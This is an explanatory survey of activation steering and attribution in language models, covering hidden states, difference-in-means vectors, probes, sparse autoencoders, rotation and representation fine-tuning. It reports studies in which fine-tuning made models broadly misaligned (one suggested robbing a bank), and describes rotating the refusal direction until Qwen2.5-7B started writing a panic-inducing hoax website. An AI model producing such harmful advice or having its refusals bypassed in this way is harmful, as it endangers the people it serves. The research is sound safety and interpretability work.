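# Steering language models through their hidden states, and using hidden states to attribute behaviour

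## Hidden states, weights and what attribution means

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Before each piece, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which researchers can read or change while the model runs. Changing them to alter the model's behaviour is called steering. Attribution is the search for what caused the model to write something, and hidden states are one place researchers look.

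In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,400 medical questions with subtly harmful answers. They then asked it eight open-ended questions, thirty times each, and used a second model to grade the replies. It graded 20.74% as misaligned, meaning coherent but clearly at odds with human interests. A copy trained on sound medical answers gave no such replies. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread of bad behaviour beyond the training topic. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for ways to make money quickly, it listed robbing a bank first.

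Vetter and colleagues mostly stopped the misaligned replies without retraining the model. While the model ran, they strengthened a pattern in its hidden states that the harmful training had weakened, which they label "Safety consent warning". The share of misaligned replies fell to 2.50%. Wang and colleagues instead continued training a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and found that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment. Neither fix shows why the model became misaligned. The evidence needed to show that depends on what hidden states are and how they differ from the weights that training changes.

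### Inside a transformer

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token in a table, the embedding, and gets back a vector, that is, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens there for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. Both parts read the running vector and add their result back to it:

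hidden state after a layer = hidden state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

After any number of layers, the vector therefore equals the original embedding plus everything those layers have added. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is a hidden state. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the last token's vector into one score for every entry in the vocabulary. The model turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

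Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. If a researcher adds a vector at a middle layer, it persists in the same way and reaches every later layer, so a single edit at one layer can alter the whole reply.

The weights are the numbers inside all these tables and matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the user types. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and 7.61 billion weights, according to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team. Each of its hidden states has only 3,584 numbers, according to the architecture table in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). One token produces 28 hidden states, one per layer, or about 100,000 numbers, so a conversation of 200 tokens produces about 20 million. The model keeps none of these for the next conversation,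 which produces new ones. The harmful medical data can therefore have affected Qwen's hidden states only by changing the weights, which now compute different hidden states when a question comes in.

### Directions, projections and gradients

None of the 3,584 numbers has to mean anything on its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions, which combine many of the numbers. A direction is a vector in the space of hidden states that they take to represent something, such as flattery or refusal.

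The arithmetic is the same with two numbers as with 3,584. Take a hidden state h = (3, 4) and a direction d = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The dot product multiplies the matching entries and adds the results: 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8. Since d has length 1, this is also the projection of h on d, or how far h extends along d. Adding 2 × d to the hidden state gives (4.6, 5.2) and raises the projection by 2, to 6.8. This addition is the simplest form of steering, with d as the steering vector and 2 as the steering strength.

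Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. The length of h is 5, and its cosine with d is 4.8 / 5 = 0.96. A hidden state ten times as long, (30, 40), has a projection of 48 but the same cosine. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. In 3,584 dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, with cosines typically around 0.02 in size, so a cosine that looks small may still be well outside the range expected by chance.

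The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so it is higher the worse the prediction was. Suppose a toy model has to choose between "yes" and "no", and its score for "yes" over "no" is the dot product of the hidden state (3, 4) and the weights (1, −1). The score is −1, which the logistic function converts into a probability of 27% for "yes". If "yes" was the correct token, the loss is 1.31.

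A gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each number in a chosen set increases, so the same loss has a different gradient for each set. The gradient with respect to the hidden state is (−0.73, 0.73) here, so raising the first number and lowering the second would lower the loss. Subtracting the full gradient moves the hidden state to (3.73, 3.27) and the probability of "yes" to 61%. The gradient with respect to the weights is (−2.19, −2.92). Changing the weights would have a lasting effect, because it would also affect every later input. Training repeatedly moves the weights in the direction opposite to their gradient.

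Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to each chosen weight matrix, written as the product of two much thinner matrices. Vetter and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of 32, which is the width of the thin matrices. For a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix, LoRA at this rank learns about 229,000 numbers instead of 12.8 million.

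Some researchers prefer to trace behaviour through the hidden-state gradient rather than the weight gradient. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons: weight gradients for every training example take too much compute and storage; their signal is spread thinly over billions of numbers; and a change to an individual weight has no interpretable connection to anything the model knows. The size of Qwen2.5-7B makes the first point hard to dispute when the gradient covers all the weights, though LoRA reduces the problem considerably. But training examples affect the model only by changing its weights. A method that skips the weights may need less compute and be easier to interpret, but researchers still have to show that its results reflect the real effect of the data.

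### Two questions called attribution

Someone who asks why the medical model gives harmful answers may want to know which concept inside the model produced a particular answer, or which training examples gave the model the behaviour. Answering either question is called attribution. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) call the first component attribution and the second data attribution. They also describe feature attribution, which identifies the parts of the input that mattered. They argue that the methods share most of their mathematics, but the proofs differ a great deal.

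To prove that a concept produced an answer, a researcher has to strengthen or weaken the concept's direction in the hidden state while the model runs and see whether the answer changes. Finding that the direction is strongly present is not enough, since later layers may not use it. The researcher also needs a control, to check that other disturbances of the same kind don't have the same effect. As a control for features they had chosen for their meaning, Vetter and colleagues steered well-behaved versions of their models with 50 features per model, picked at random from those that the harmful training had most amplified. On Qwen, the random features produced at best 0.20% misaligned replies on average, against 3.28% for the chosen ones. The chosen features' average is also low, because only 5 of the 25 produced the behaviour at all. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature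 causes a behaviour, even when an expert has picked the feature.

Proving that a training example gave the model a behaviour requires retraining the model without that example. Zhang and colleagues describe the classic method, leave-one-out, in which researchers remove one example, retrain, compare the two models, and repeat this for every example in the dataset. For the medical data, this would take 5,400 fine-tuning runs. It would probably reveal little, because the 5,399 similar examples left in each run could produce the same behaviour. Researchers can instead remove whole groups of examples, or estimate the effect of removal without retraining. The best-known estimation method is influence functions, which predict the effect from gradients.

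The medical experiment already provides coarse proof of this kind. Replacing all the harmful answers with sound ones cut the rate of misaligned replies from 20.74% to zero, so the harmful answers caused the behaviour as a group. Which of them contributed most remains unknown. Li and colleagues built simpler cases in which they knew the responsible examples in advance. In a set of 1,000 training examples, they planted 100 with a factual error, replacing Ag, the symbol for silver, with Na, the symbol for sodium. The Qwen model trained on this set repeated the error on 80.3% of test questions, for instance by naming Na as the element with atomic number 47. A model trained on clean data never made the error. Researchers can then score an attribution method on whether it ranks the planted examples first, though the retraining evidence still covers the 100 examples together, not individually.

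Steering can show that a feature controls a behaviour without showing which training data the feature came from. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features their steering had shown could control the misbehaviour, and found many about villains, domination and control. Fine-tuning Gemma and Llama models on such documents, recast as questions and answers, did not reliably make the models misaligned, although the documents had seemed the obvious source. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.58%, in a model that also gave incoherent replies 32% of the time. The team calls its document search correlational because it could not add or remove the documents during the original training.

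### The early history of steering

The first steering vectors were found in small models. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, froze the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2 and used gradient descent to search, one sentence at a time, for a vector that would make the model write exactly that sentence. This worked almost perfectly in the middle layers but mostly failed at the embedding. They also averaged the vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, subtracted one average from the other, and used the result to flip the sentiment of new reviews. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, made vectors without a search. They ran the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of hidden states from the other, and added the difference to the hidden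 states of an unrelated prompt. A similar vector for weddings made a larger GPT-2 mention weddings in over 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without it. The same year, Zou and colleagues extended the approach to concepts such as honesty and emotion, under the name representation engineering. Because a vector from a single pair of prompts is noisy, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (often cited as Rimsky et al. 2024), averaged over hundreds of pairs that differed only in the answer letter, an early use of what researchers now call a difference in means. They tested it on seven behaviours of Llama 2 Chat, including sycophancy and refusal. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, use representation engineering and contrastive activation addition as baselines for a system that edits hidden states from a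 written description of the desired behaviour. Researchers have since steered personality, factuality and expressions of uncertainty as well, though according to Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, it remains unclear exactly why such a simple edit works.

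## Finding a direction that stands for a behaviour

Turner et al. and Panickssery et al. both got their vectors by subtracting hidden states on contrasting prompts. There are now several other ways to find a direction. The methods differ in the data they need and in what else the vector can pick up besides the intended behaviour. For example, a vector meant for sycophancy may also contain a preference for answer A, and nobody could tell this by looking at its 3,584 numbers.

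### Subtracting one average from another

The difference in means requires two sets of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The researcher runs the model on each text, reads the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token, and averages within each set. In the general form that Bigelow and colleagues give, the direction is

d = (average h with the behaviour) − (average h without it)

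Suppose the hidden states with the behaviour are (3, 1) and (2, 2), and those without it are (1, 1) and (0, 2). The averages are (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 1.5), so their difference is d = (2, 0). The second number varies from text to text, but its average is the same in both sets, so it cancels.

The second number would not cancel if the two sets were badly matched. Suppose it tracks how formal a text is, and the texts without the behaviour are more formal, with hidden states (1, 3) and (0, 4). Their average is now (0.5, 3.5), and d becomes (2, −2). Steering with d would then also make the model less formal.

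Researchers use pairs of nearly identical prompts so that whatever the two prompts share cancels out. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, such as one about whether the model would consent to a change that made it use more slang. They appended the letter of the consenting answer to one copy of each question and the letter of the refusing answer to the other, then read the hidden state at that letter. They subtracted the hidden states within each pair and averaged the differences, which gives the same vector as subtracting one group's average from the other's. The method takes little compute because it needs only forward passes. Generating a vector took them less than five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two GPUs.

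Good pairs are harder to find for some targets. A question can be answered or refused, but a word such as "bank" has no natural opposite. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) instead contrasts lists of clues written by a language model. To steer from "bank" to "treasury", it uses two lists that both include "money" and "finance", but only one includes "teller" and only the other includes "bonds". Pairs can also differ in more than the intended trait. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example pair for formality. One prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance, and the other asks for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. The prompts also differ in medium and recipient, and averaging over more pairs of the same kind would not remove these differences.

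### Answer letters and chat templates

Panickssery and colleagues plotted the hidden states for copies of a question that differed only in the final letter, and could always separate them by whether that letter was A or B. They could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers, and the change was sometimes abrupt. For refusal in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 Chat, the separation was missing at layer 9 and clear at layer 10. The letter's effect stays in the vector if the answer showing the behaviour is always A, but cancels out in the average if that answer is A in half of the questions and B in the rest.

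Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, measured how much a steering vector can depend on an answer's letter instead of its meaning. They used NormBank, a dataset of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation, and always gave these labels the letters A, B and C in that order. A vector meant to push the model from "taboo" to "expected" therefore also pushes it from A to C. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. Under the original letters, steering raised the log-likelihood of the target answer over its alternative by 4.63, averaged over four models and after subtracting the effect of random vectors. With A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, the push towards the old target letter was still 3.00, while the push towards the target meaning was −0.33, slightly in the wrong direction.

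The effect carried over when the team replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, so the vectors seem to encode something like "the third label" rather than the letter C. A component with only 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the effect. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements, however, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter. Panickssery and colleagues also changed the model's free-form answers, in which no letters appear, so their vectors must encode more than letters. Still, a gain on multiple-choice questions in the format used to build the vector is poor evidence that the vector stands for the behaviour.

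Another source of contamination is the chat template, the fixed layout of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested eight open models and found that the template alone makes them more likely to add disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and less likely to write "I feel". In three of the models, adding a single direction produced the disclaimers without the template. If a researcher used the template for only one of the two sets of examples, the vector would therefore probably include some of this effect, whatever the examples were about.

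### Probes

A probe is a classifier that predicts from a hidden state h whether the behaviour is present. A linear probe computes w · h + b and predicts "yes" if the result is above zero. Training sets the vector w and the number b, and w can then serve as a direction for the behaviour.

A probe is trained on the same labelled hidden states as the difference in means but can give a different direction. In the example above, the two numbers in each hidden state add up to 4 with the behaviour and to 2 without it. A probe trained to leave the widest possible gap between the sets has w = (1, 1) and b = −3. The cosine between (1, 1) and the difference in means, (2, 0), is only 0.71. The second number has the same average in both sets, so on its own it carries no information about the behaviour. The probe gives it weight because it offsets variation in the first number, which makes the prediction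 cleaner. Steering with (1, 1) would needlessly increase the second number.

The best direction for detecting a behaviour may not be the best for causing it. A probe can also rely on any cue that happens to separate its training examples, including the letters. Some researchers use different directions for detecting and causing a behaviour. Inference-time intervention, a 2023 method for making answers more truthful, uses probes to choose attention heads, the parallel units within a layer's attention. It then shifts the output of those heads along the line between the two averages, as Panickssery and colleagues point out.

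### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Researchers train it on hidden states from a large body of text to rewrite each one as a sum:

h ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

The vectors, f, are the features, a dictionary of directions that stays the same for every input. The amounts, a, vary with the input, and training penalises them so that nearly all are zero for any one hidden state. If the dictionary contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the hidden state (3, 4) can be written as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The second version uses one feature instead of two and has a lower penalty.

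A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of unnamed directions, called features. A person or another model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a label, and a researcher who wants to steer picks a feature by its label. Most of the risk comes from this choice, because a plausible label is weak evidence that the feature causes the behaviour, as steering tests by Vetter and colleagues showed. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods on a benchmark, *AXBENCH*, and found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines such as the difference in means. Sparse autoencoders are still useful when nobody knows in advance which behaviour to look for, since every other method so far starts with examples of the behaviour.

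### Training the vector itself

These calculations don't measure how well the direction steers. A researcher can instead search for the vector that makes the desired text most likely. The researcher freezes the model's weights and trains only a vector v, which is added to the hidden state h at one layer. Because v is added to h, the loss has the same gradient with respect to both. In the earlier toy model that chose between "yes" and "no", a single step from v = (0, 0) therefore gives v = (0.73, −0.73), the same change that made "yes" the more likely answer. Real training repeats such steps over many prompts, so that one vector has to work for all of them.

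Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, set out the main variants. Each training example consists of an instruction, an ordinary reply and a steered reply that contains the desired concept. The simplest variant minimises the loss on the steered reply. Cao and colleagues proposed a method in 2024, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), that compares the two replies. With p for the probability from the unmodified model and pᵥ for the probability with the vector added, it computes

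Δ = log [pᵥ(steered) / p(steered)] − log [pᵥ(ordinary) / p(ordinary)]

If the vector doubles the probability of the steered reply and halves that of the ordinary one, Δ = ln 2 + ln 2 ≈ 1.39. The loss is −log σ(αβΔ), where σ is the logistic function, β is 0.1 and α is a steering strength drawn at random between −1 and 1. When α is negative, training favours the ordinary reply, so the same vector can increase the behaviour with a positive α and reduce it with a negative one.

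Wu and colleagues suspect that comparing against the unmodified model limits BiPO, because some steering goals are far from anything that model would normally write, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), directly compares the two replies' probabilities per token and gives more weight to the steered reply when the unmodified model would rarely produce it. On four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion weights, RePS beat both BiPO and the simplest variant, but an instruction in the prompt worked better than all three.

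Finding a direction takes little data. Wu and colleagues used 72 pairs of replies for a concept, and *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites work in which one example was enough. With so little data, the vector can pick up whatever else the steered replies have in common. GPT-4o-mini wrote those replies, so the vector could also capture any of its habits that appear in them but not in the ordinary replies.

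Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, states that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than differences in means, with less harm to text quality and less spillover into other behaviours. Hewitt cites Cao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and a separate note, "Distinguishing Forms from Estimators". An estimator is a method of finding the vector, as opposed to the form of the edit made with it. Hewitt's experiments give reasons to doubt that a trained vector is one of the model's own concepts, and better steering doesn't settle the question.

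### From a trait's description to a vector

Writing contrasting examples by hand is impractical for hundreds of traits. Chen and colleagues automated the job in 2025 under the name persona vectors, and several teams have since reused their procedure. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) applies it to 240 traits. For each trait, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a one-sentence description, a scoring rubric and five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's question. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it. The model under study then answered questions under both kinds of prompt. The questions came from a fixed pool of 240, which ranged from ethics to everyday advice so that no single subject would dominate.

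A judge model then removes the replies that failed to follow the instruction. In *Persona Matters* (2026), a reply had to score at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence to be kept. The researchers average the hidden states over the tokens of each remaining reply, then over all replies of each kind, and subtract one average from the other. This gives one vector per layer. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) chose among these vectors by steering at one layer at a time, with a strength of 2, and keeping the layer that brought out the trait most strongly while coherence stayed at 50 or above. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) also applied the procedure to 240 traits to look for the main ways they vary. Other researchers use persona vectors to screen training data.

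This method depends on the model playing the part when asked. *Anatomy of Post-Training* filtered the replies, but used the full set if fewer than five passed on either side. This happened only for "evil", so the average for that trait included replies that had failed the test. That is unfortunate because safety researchers most want clean vectors for harmful traits. Even when every reply passes, the model is acting on an instruction, and the vector may partly represent that.

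### Which texts and tokens to read

Persona vectors come from replies that already show the trait. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (July 2026) found that text containing a behaviour is often the wrong source of hidden states for steering towards it. They steered three models of 7 to 9 billion weights towards 20 targets, including mentions of cats or coffee, an angry style, refusal and readable nonsense. Only the source of the hidden states changed between conditions. A reply counted as a success if a judge model found both the target and normal, readable text. The table gives the success rates, averaged over the models and over several ways of turning the states into a vector.

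| Text given to the model | Hidden state at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 48% | 33% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 25% | 43% |
| Answer only | 22% | 20% |

The best source was a prompt containing an instruction to produce the behaviour and a question, but no example of the behaviour. At the prompt's last token, the model is about to start its answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good steering vector comes from states in which the model is preparing the behaviour, and that states recorded after the behaviour has appeared are much weaker. On Qwen, averaging over the instruction, question and answer together did slightly better, at 53% against 51%. The persona recipe falls between the conditions in the table because it keeps the instruction in the context but averages over the reply alone.

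The team tested the explanation on tasks with one-word answers, such as giving the antonym of "big". Once the model has written "small", it has no antonym left to work out. States from just before the answer steered far better than an average over text that included the answer. The model has to keep up a style throughout the reply, however, which would explain why averages over whole replies sometimes work. Ye and colleagues took vectors built on full exchanges and removed the direction found just before the behaviour. Success fell from 52% to 31% on Gemma and from 53% to 33% on Qwen.

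States from just before an answer contain more than the behaviour, including the question and the chat format. The team therefore ran each prompt twice, once in full and once with only the final question and the opening words of the answer, and subtracted the second state from the first, a method they call tail subtraction. On Gemma, it raised the success rate of a simple average to 86%, from 60% with ordinary negative examples. These are the best scores over many layers and strengths, so a user who had to fix both in advance should expect lower ones. The study also did not test vectors trained by gradient descent. Since a better choice of text alone added 26 points, part of the advantage Hewitt reports for trained vectors may come from comparing them with differences in means computed from poorly chosen text.

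Tail subtraction would probably not help with the vectors of Gao and colleagues that followed the answer letter. Those vectors also came from the token just before the answer, where the model is about to write a letter. The shortened prompt doesn't make the model favour that letter, so the subtraction would not remove the preference.

Two later results suggest that the choice of examples matters well beyond these tasks. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, analysed how GPT-6 Astra improved a small Qwen model's mathematics by suppressing its tendency to get stuck in repetitive loops. The direction Astra built from short synthetic texts with and without repetition worked substantially better than one built from the Qwen model's real outputs. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*,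 compared nine ways of extracting a vector for risk-taking in four models. The directions that changed the models' reported appetite for risk were largely separate from those that changed how they acted in a task. A vector built from questionnaire answers may therefore have little effect on the behaviour the questionnaire covers.

### Directions without contrasting examples

Researchers can also find a direction by comparing two models on one text instead of one model on two texts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts the hidden states of the original model from those of a fine-tuned copy, on the first few tokens of random text. Adding the difference to the model's hidden states as it runs produces text that resembles the fine-tuning data. This method requires a fine-tuned model, and the direction reflects the format of the training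 data as well as any behaviour.

In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand compute their vectors without behavioural examples. They look for the small changes at one layer that move a later layer the most, which takes about 15 runs of the model for each pair of layers. The calculation doesn't show how a vector will change the text, so someone has to steer with each one to find out.

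Finding a direction from a list of words would be more convenient. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a technique at Anthropic for reading which concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. Elie explains the calculation, known as the J-lens, in *J-space, open models*. It measures how a small change to the hidden state at one layer changes the hidden state at the final layer, averages this over many prompts and positions, and stores the result as a matrix J. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector u in the model's last matrix, and this vector determines how the final hidden state affects the token's score. The product Jᵀu is the direction at the earlier layer that, on average, raises that token's score fastest. For example, if J doubles the first number of a hidden state and leaves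 the second unchanged, a token with u = (1, −1) has the direction (2, −1).

In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (September 2026), Makwana ran this in reverse on Qwen3-1.7B, going from a couple of words about a behaviour to a steering vector. It worked well for simple behaviours such as writing everything in capitals. The usual vector for that behaviour had come from a model fine-tuned to write in capitals. For complex behaviours, the vectors were brittle and made the model hallucinate. Makwana tested only one very small model, so a larger one might do better, but some behaviours have no characteristic vocabulary. A sycophantic answer, for example, agrees with whatever the user believes, so its words change with every question.

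## Changing the hidden state while the model runs

A researcher who has found a direction usually adds it to the hidden state, but can also remove it from the hidden state, rotate the hidden state towards it, or train a small module to make the edit. Some of these operations have the same effect as a particular change to the weights. The operations differ mostly in how far they move the hidden state and whether that distance depends on the text.

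### Addition, removal and rotation

Addition moves every hidden state by the same amount, the steering vector v times the steering strength α:

h′ = h + αv

With h = (1, 2), v = (1, 0) and α = 3, the new hidden state is (4, 2).

Removal, also known as directional ablation, subtracts the projection. For a v of length 1,

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The projection of (1, 2) on (1, 0) is 1, so removing it leaves (0, 2). Removal has no strength to tune, because it always sets the projection to zero. But a projection of zero doesn't always mean the behaviour is absent. If hidden states without the behaviour have a projection of about −2 and those with it about 2, removal puts the projection halfway between them.

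Vu and Nguyen (2025) describe a different problem with addition in *Angular Steering*. Hidden states get much longer from layer to layer, so a strength that works at one layer may do almost nothing at a later one. Current models also rescale the hidden state to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward part uses it, so these parts respond only to its direction. The table shows the effect of each operation on (1, 2) and on a hidden state ten times as long. Both start at an angle of 63° to v.

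| Operation | (1, 2) becomes | Angle to v | (10, 20) becomes | Angle to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, α = 3 | (4, 2) | 27° | (13, 20) | 57° |
| Removal | (0, 2) | 90° | (0, 20) | 90° |
| Rotation to 27° | (2, 1) | 27° | (20, 10) | 27° |

Adding the steering vector doubles the length of the short hidden state but barely changes the direction of the long one. Rotation keeps both lengths the same and brings both states to the same angle, so a given setting has the same meaning at every layer.

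In 3,584 dimensions, a rotation needs a plane to take place in. Vu and Nguyen steered refusal, and took as one axis the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests. The other axis captures how that difference varies across layers. If p is the part of h that lies in the plane, and b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 in it, rotating to the angle θ gives

h′ = h − p + |p|(b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ)

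As θ moved around the full circle in steps of 10°, the models went from refusing to complying and back. Asked for a hoax website that would cause panic, Qwen2.5-7B refused at 20° and started writing the site at 200°. The two smallest models, with about 3 billion weights each, often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles. Rotating only the hidden states with a positive projection on the refusal direction largely prevented this. Rotation hardly changes a hidden state that has only a small component in the plane.

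### Strength that depends on the text

A fixed α pushes equally hard on a hidden state that already shows the behaviour and on one that doesn't. The alternative is to compute the strength from the hidden state:

h′ = h + α(h)v

Removal is one case of this, with α(h) = −h · v. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) learns the function from examples. It sets α(h) = c · h + b and trains the vector c and the number b at each layer, while v stays fixed at the direction a probe found. Suppose v = (1, 0) and training gives c = (−1, 0) and b = 3. The hidden state (1, 2) then gets a strength of 2 and (5, 2) gets a strength of −2, so both end at (3, 2).

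The team tested this on 11 tasks, with 10 example replies for each. Average accuracy was 86.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 65.1% for the best fixed strength they found, and 88.0% on Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 74.4%. Averaged over four models, accuracy on step-by-step arithmetic rose from 42% to 76%, but it hardly improved for making text more positive and fell slightly for ornate vocabulary. A constant push is probably enough to make text positive, because a reply can be cheerful from start to finish. Part of the gap may also arise because the fixed version used one strength for all layers, although vector lengths differ between layers.

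With a learned strength, even a random direction reached 72.4% on Qwen, more than the probe's direction reached with a fixed strength. Successful steering with a learned strength is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents the behaviour.

Prompts usually steer better than vectors, and Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked at what a prompt does to the hidden states. They ran the same reply through the model with and without an instruction such as one to be sycophantic, and subtracted. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, unlike the constant push of a steering vector. They then trained a replacement for the prompt:

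h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

The maximum allows the edit to be zero at tokens where the prompt would have had little effect. Training adjusts w, b and v until the steered hidden states match those the prompt produced.

They compared trait scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination at the point where steered replies were as coherent as prompted ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the prompt scored 96 out of 100. When steering at one layer, the usual difference in means scored 30, while a vector trained to imitate the prompt scored 50 at constant strength and 75 when its strength varied by token. Steering at every layer raised these last two scores to 91 and 96, and on a smaller Llama the constant version did slightly better than the variable one. Varying the strength by token therefore matters most when only one layer is available. The method was also less effective than prompting for instructions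 about format. Gemma 2 9B followed 86% of these when they were in the prompt and at most 72% when steered.

### Representation fine-tuning and UniSteer

Researchers can also train the whole edit, including its direction. Wu and colleagues introduced representation fine-tuning (ReFT) in 2024. It freezes the model and learns a low-rank change to the hidden states, much as LoRA learns a low-rank change to the weights. Its main form is

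h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are a few perpendicular vectors of length 1, and Rh gives the projections of h onto them. The edit replaces these projections with the target values Wh + b. If R has the single row (1, 0) and Wh + b is 5, the edit changes h from (1, 2) to (5, 2).

Hsu and colleagues used a simpler variant of ReFT with one direction per layer. It has the same formula as their own method, except that training also chooses v. Across ten tasks with 10 examples each, ReFT averaged 77% on Qwen2.5-7B and their method averaged 86%. On the 1-billion-weight Llama, ReFT scored higher, at 65% to 58%. Letting training choose v makes the result harder to interpret. When they used ReFT's directions to detect the relevant concept, accuracy averaged 69% over Qwen's layers, barely above the 66% for random directions, while the probe's directions reached 96%.

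ReFT and steering vectors must be fitted again for each behaviour. UniSteer, the system by Shi and colleagues that takes a written description of the behaviour, is fitted once per language model. It uses flow matching, a technique from image generation in which a network learns to turn random noise into realistic data in small steps. UniSteer trains its network on hidden states, each paired with a description such as "Be helpful".

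In training, the network sees a blend of noise a₀ and a real hidden state a₁:

aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + ta₁

It has to predict the direction of travel, a₁ − a₀, from the blend, the description, the layer and the token's position. If the noise a₀ is (−1, 0) and the hidden state a₁ is (1, 2), the halfway blend is (0, 1) and the correct prediction is (2, 2). To edit a hidden state, UniSteer follows these predictions backwards from t = 1 to t = 1 − λ, using a description of the current behaviour, and then forwards again using a description of the desired one. The edit strength λ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which goes all the way back to noise.

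On Qwen2.5-7B, UniSteer scored 82 out of 100 for persona traits, and contrastive activation addition scored 81. On the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen, UniSteer led by 78 to 28. These averages leave out replies that scored 40 or less for coherence. The gains were small for requests with many constraints, where a written description should have the greatest advantage. With ten constraints, the share that Qwen2.5-7B satisfied rose from 10.4% to 13.1%, and with five it stayed at 21.5%. Shi and colleagues have not yet tested long conversations or complex reasoning.

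### Choosing layers, tokens and dimensions

The standard way to choose a layer is to try them all. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) did this for seven behaviours in four models. Raj steered at each layer with strengths of 1 and −1, found the layer where the behaviour differed most between the two, and then tried nine strengths at that layer and its neighbours. The best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through the two Llama models and Mistral, and 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5.

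Those ranges don't apply to other kinds of vector. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) designs its own kind of direction, and for refusal the best layers were 20 in Qwen, 10 in Llama and 8 in Mistral. The best layer may even vary between prompts. *Where to Steer* (2026) trains a predictor that picks a layer for each prompt, and *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) also lets the number of layers vary.

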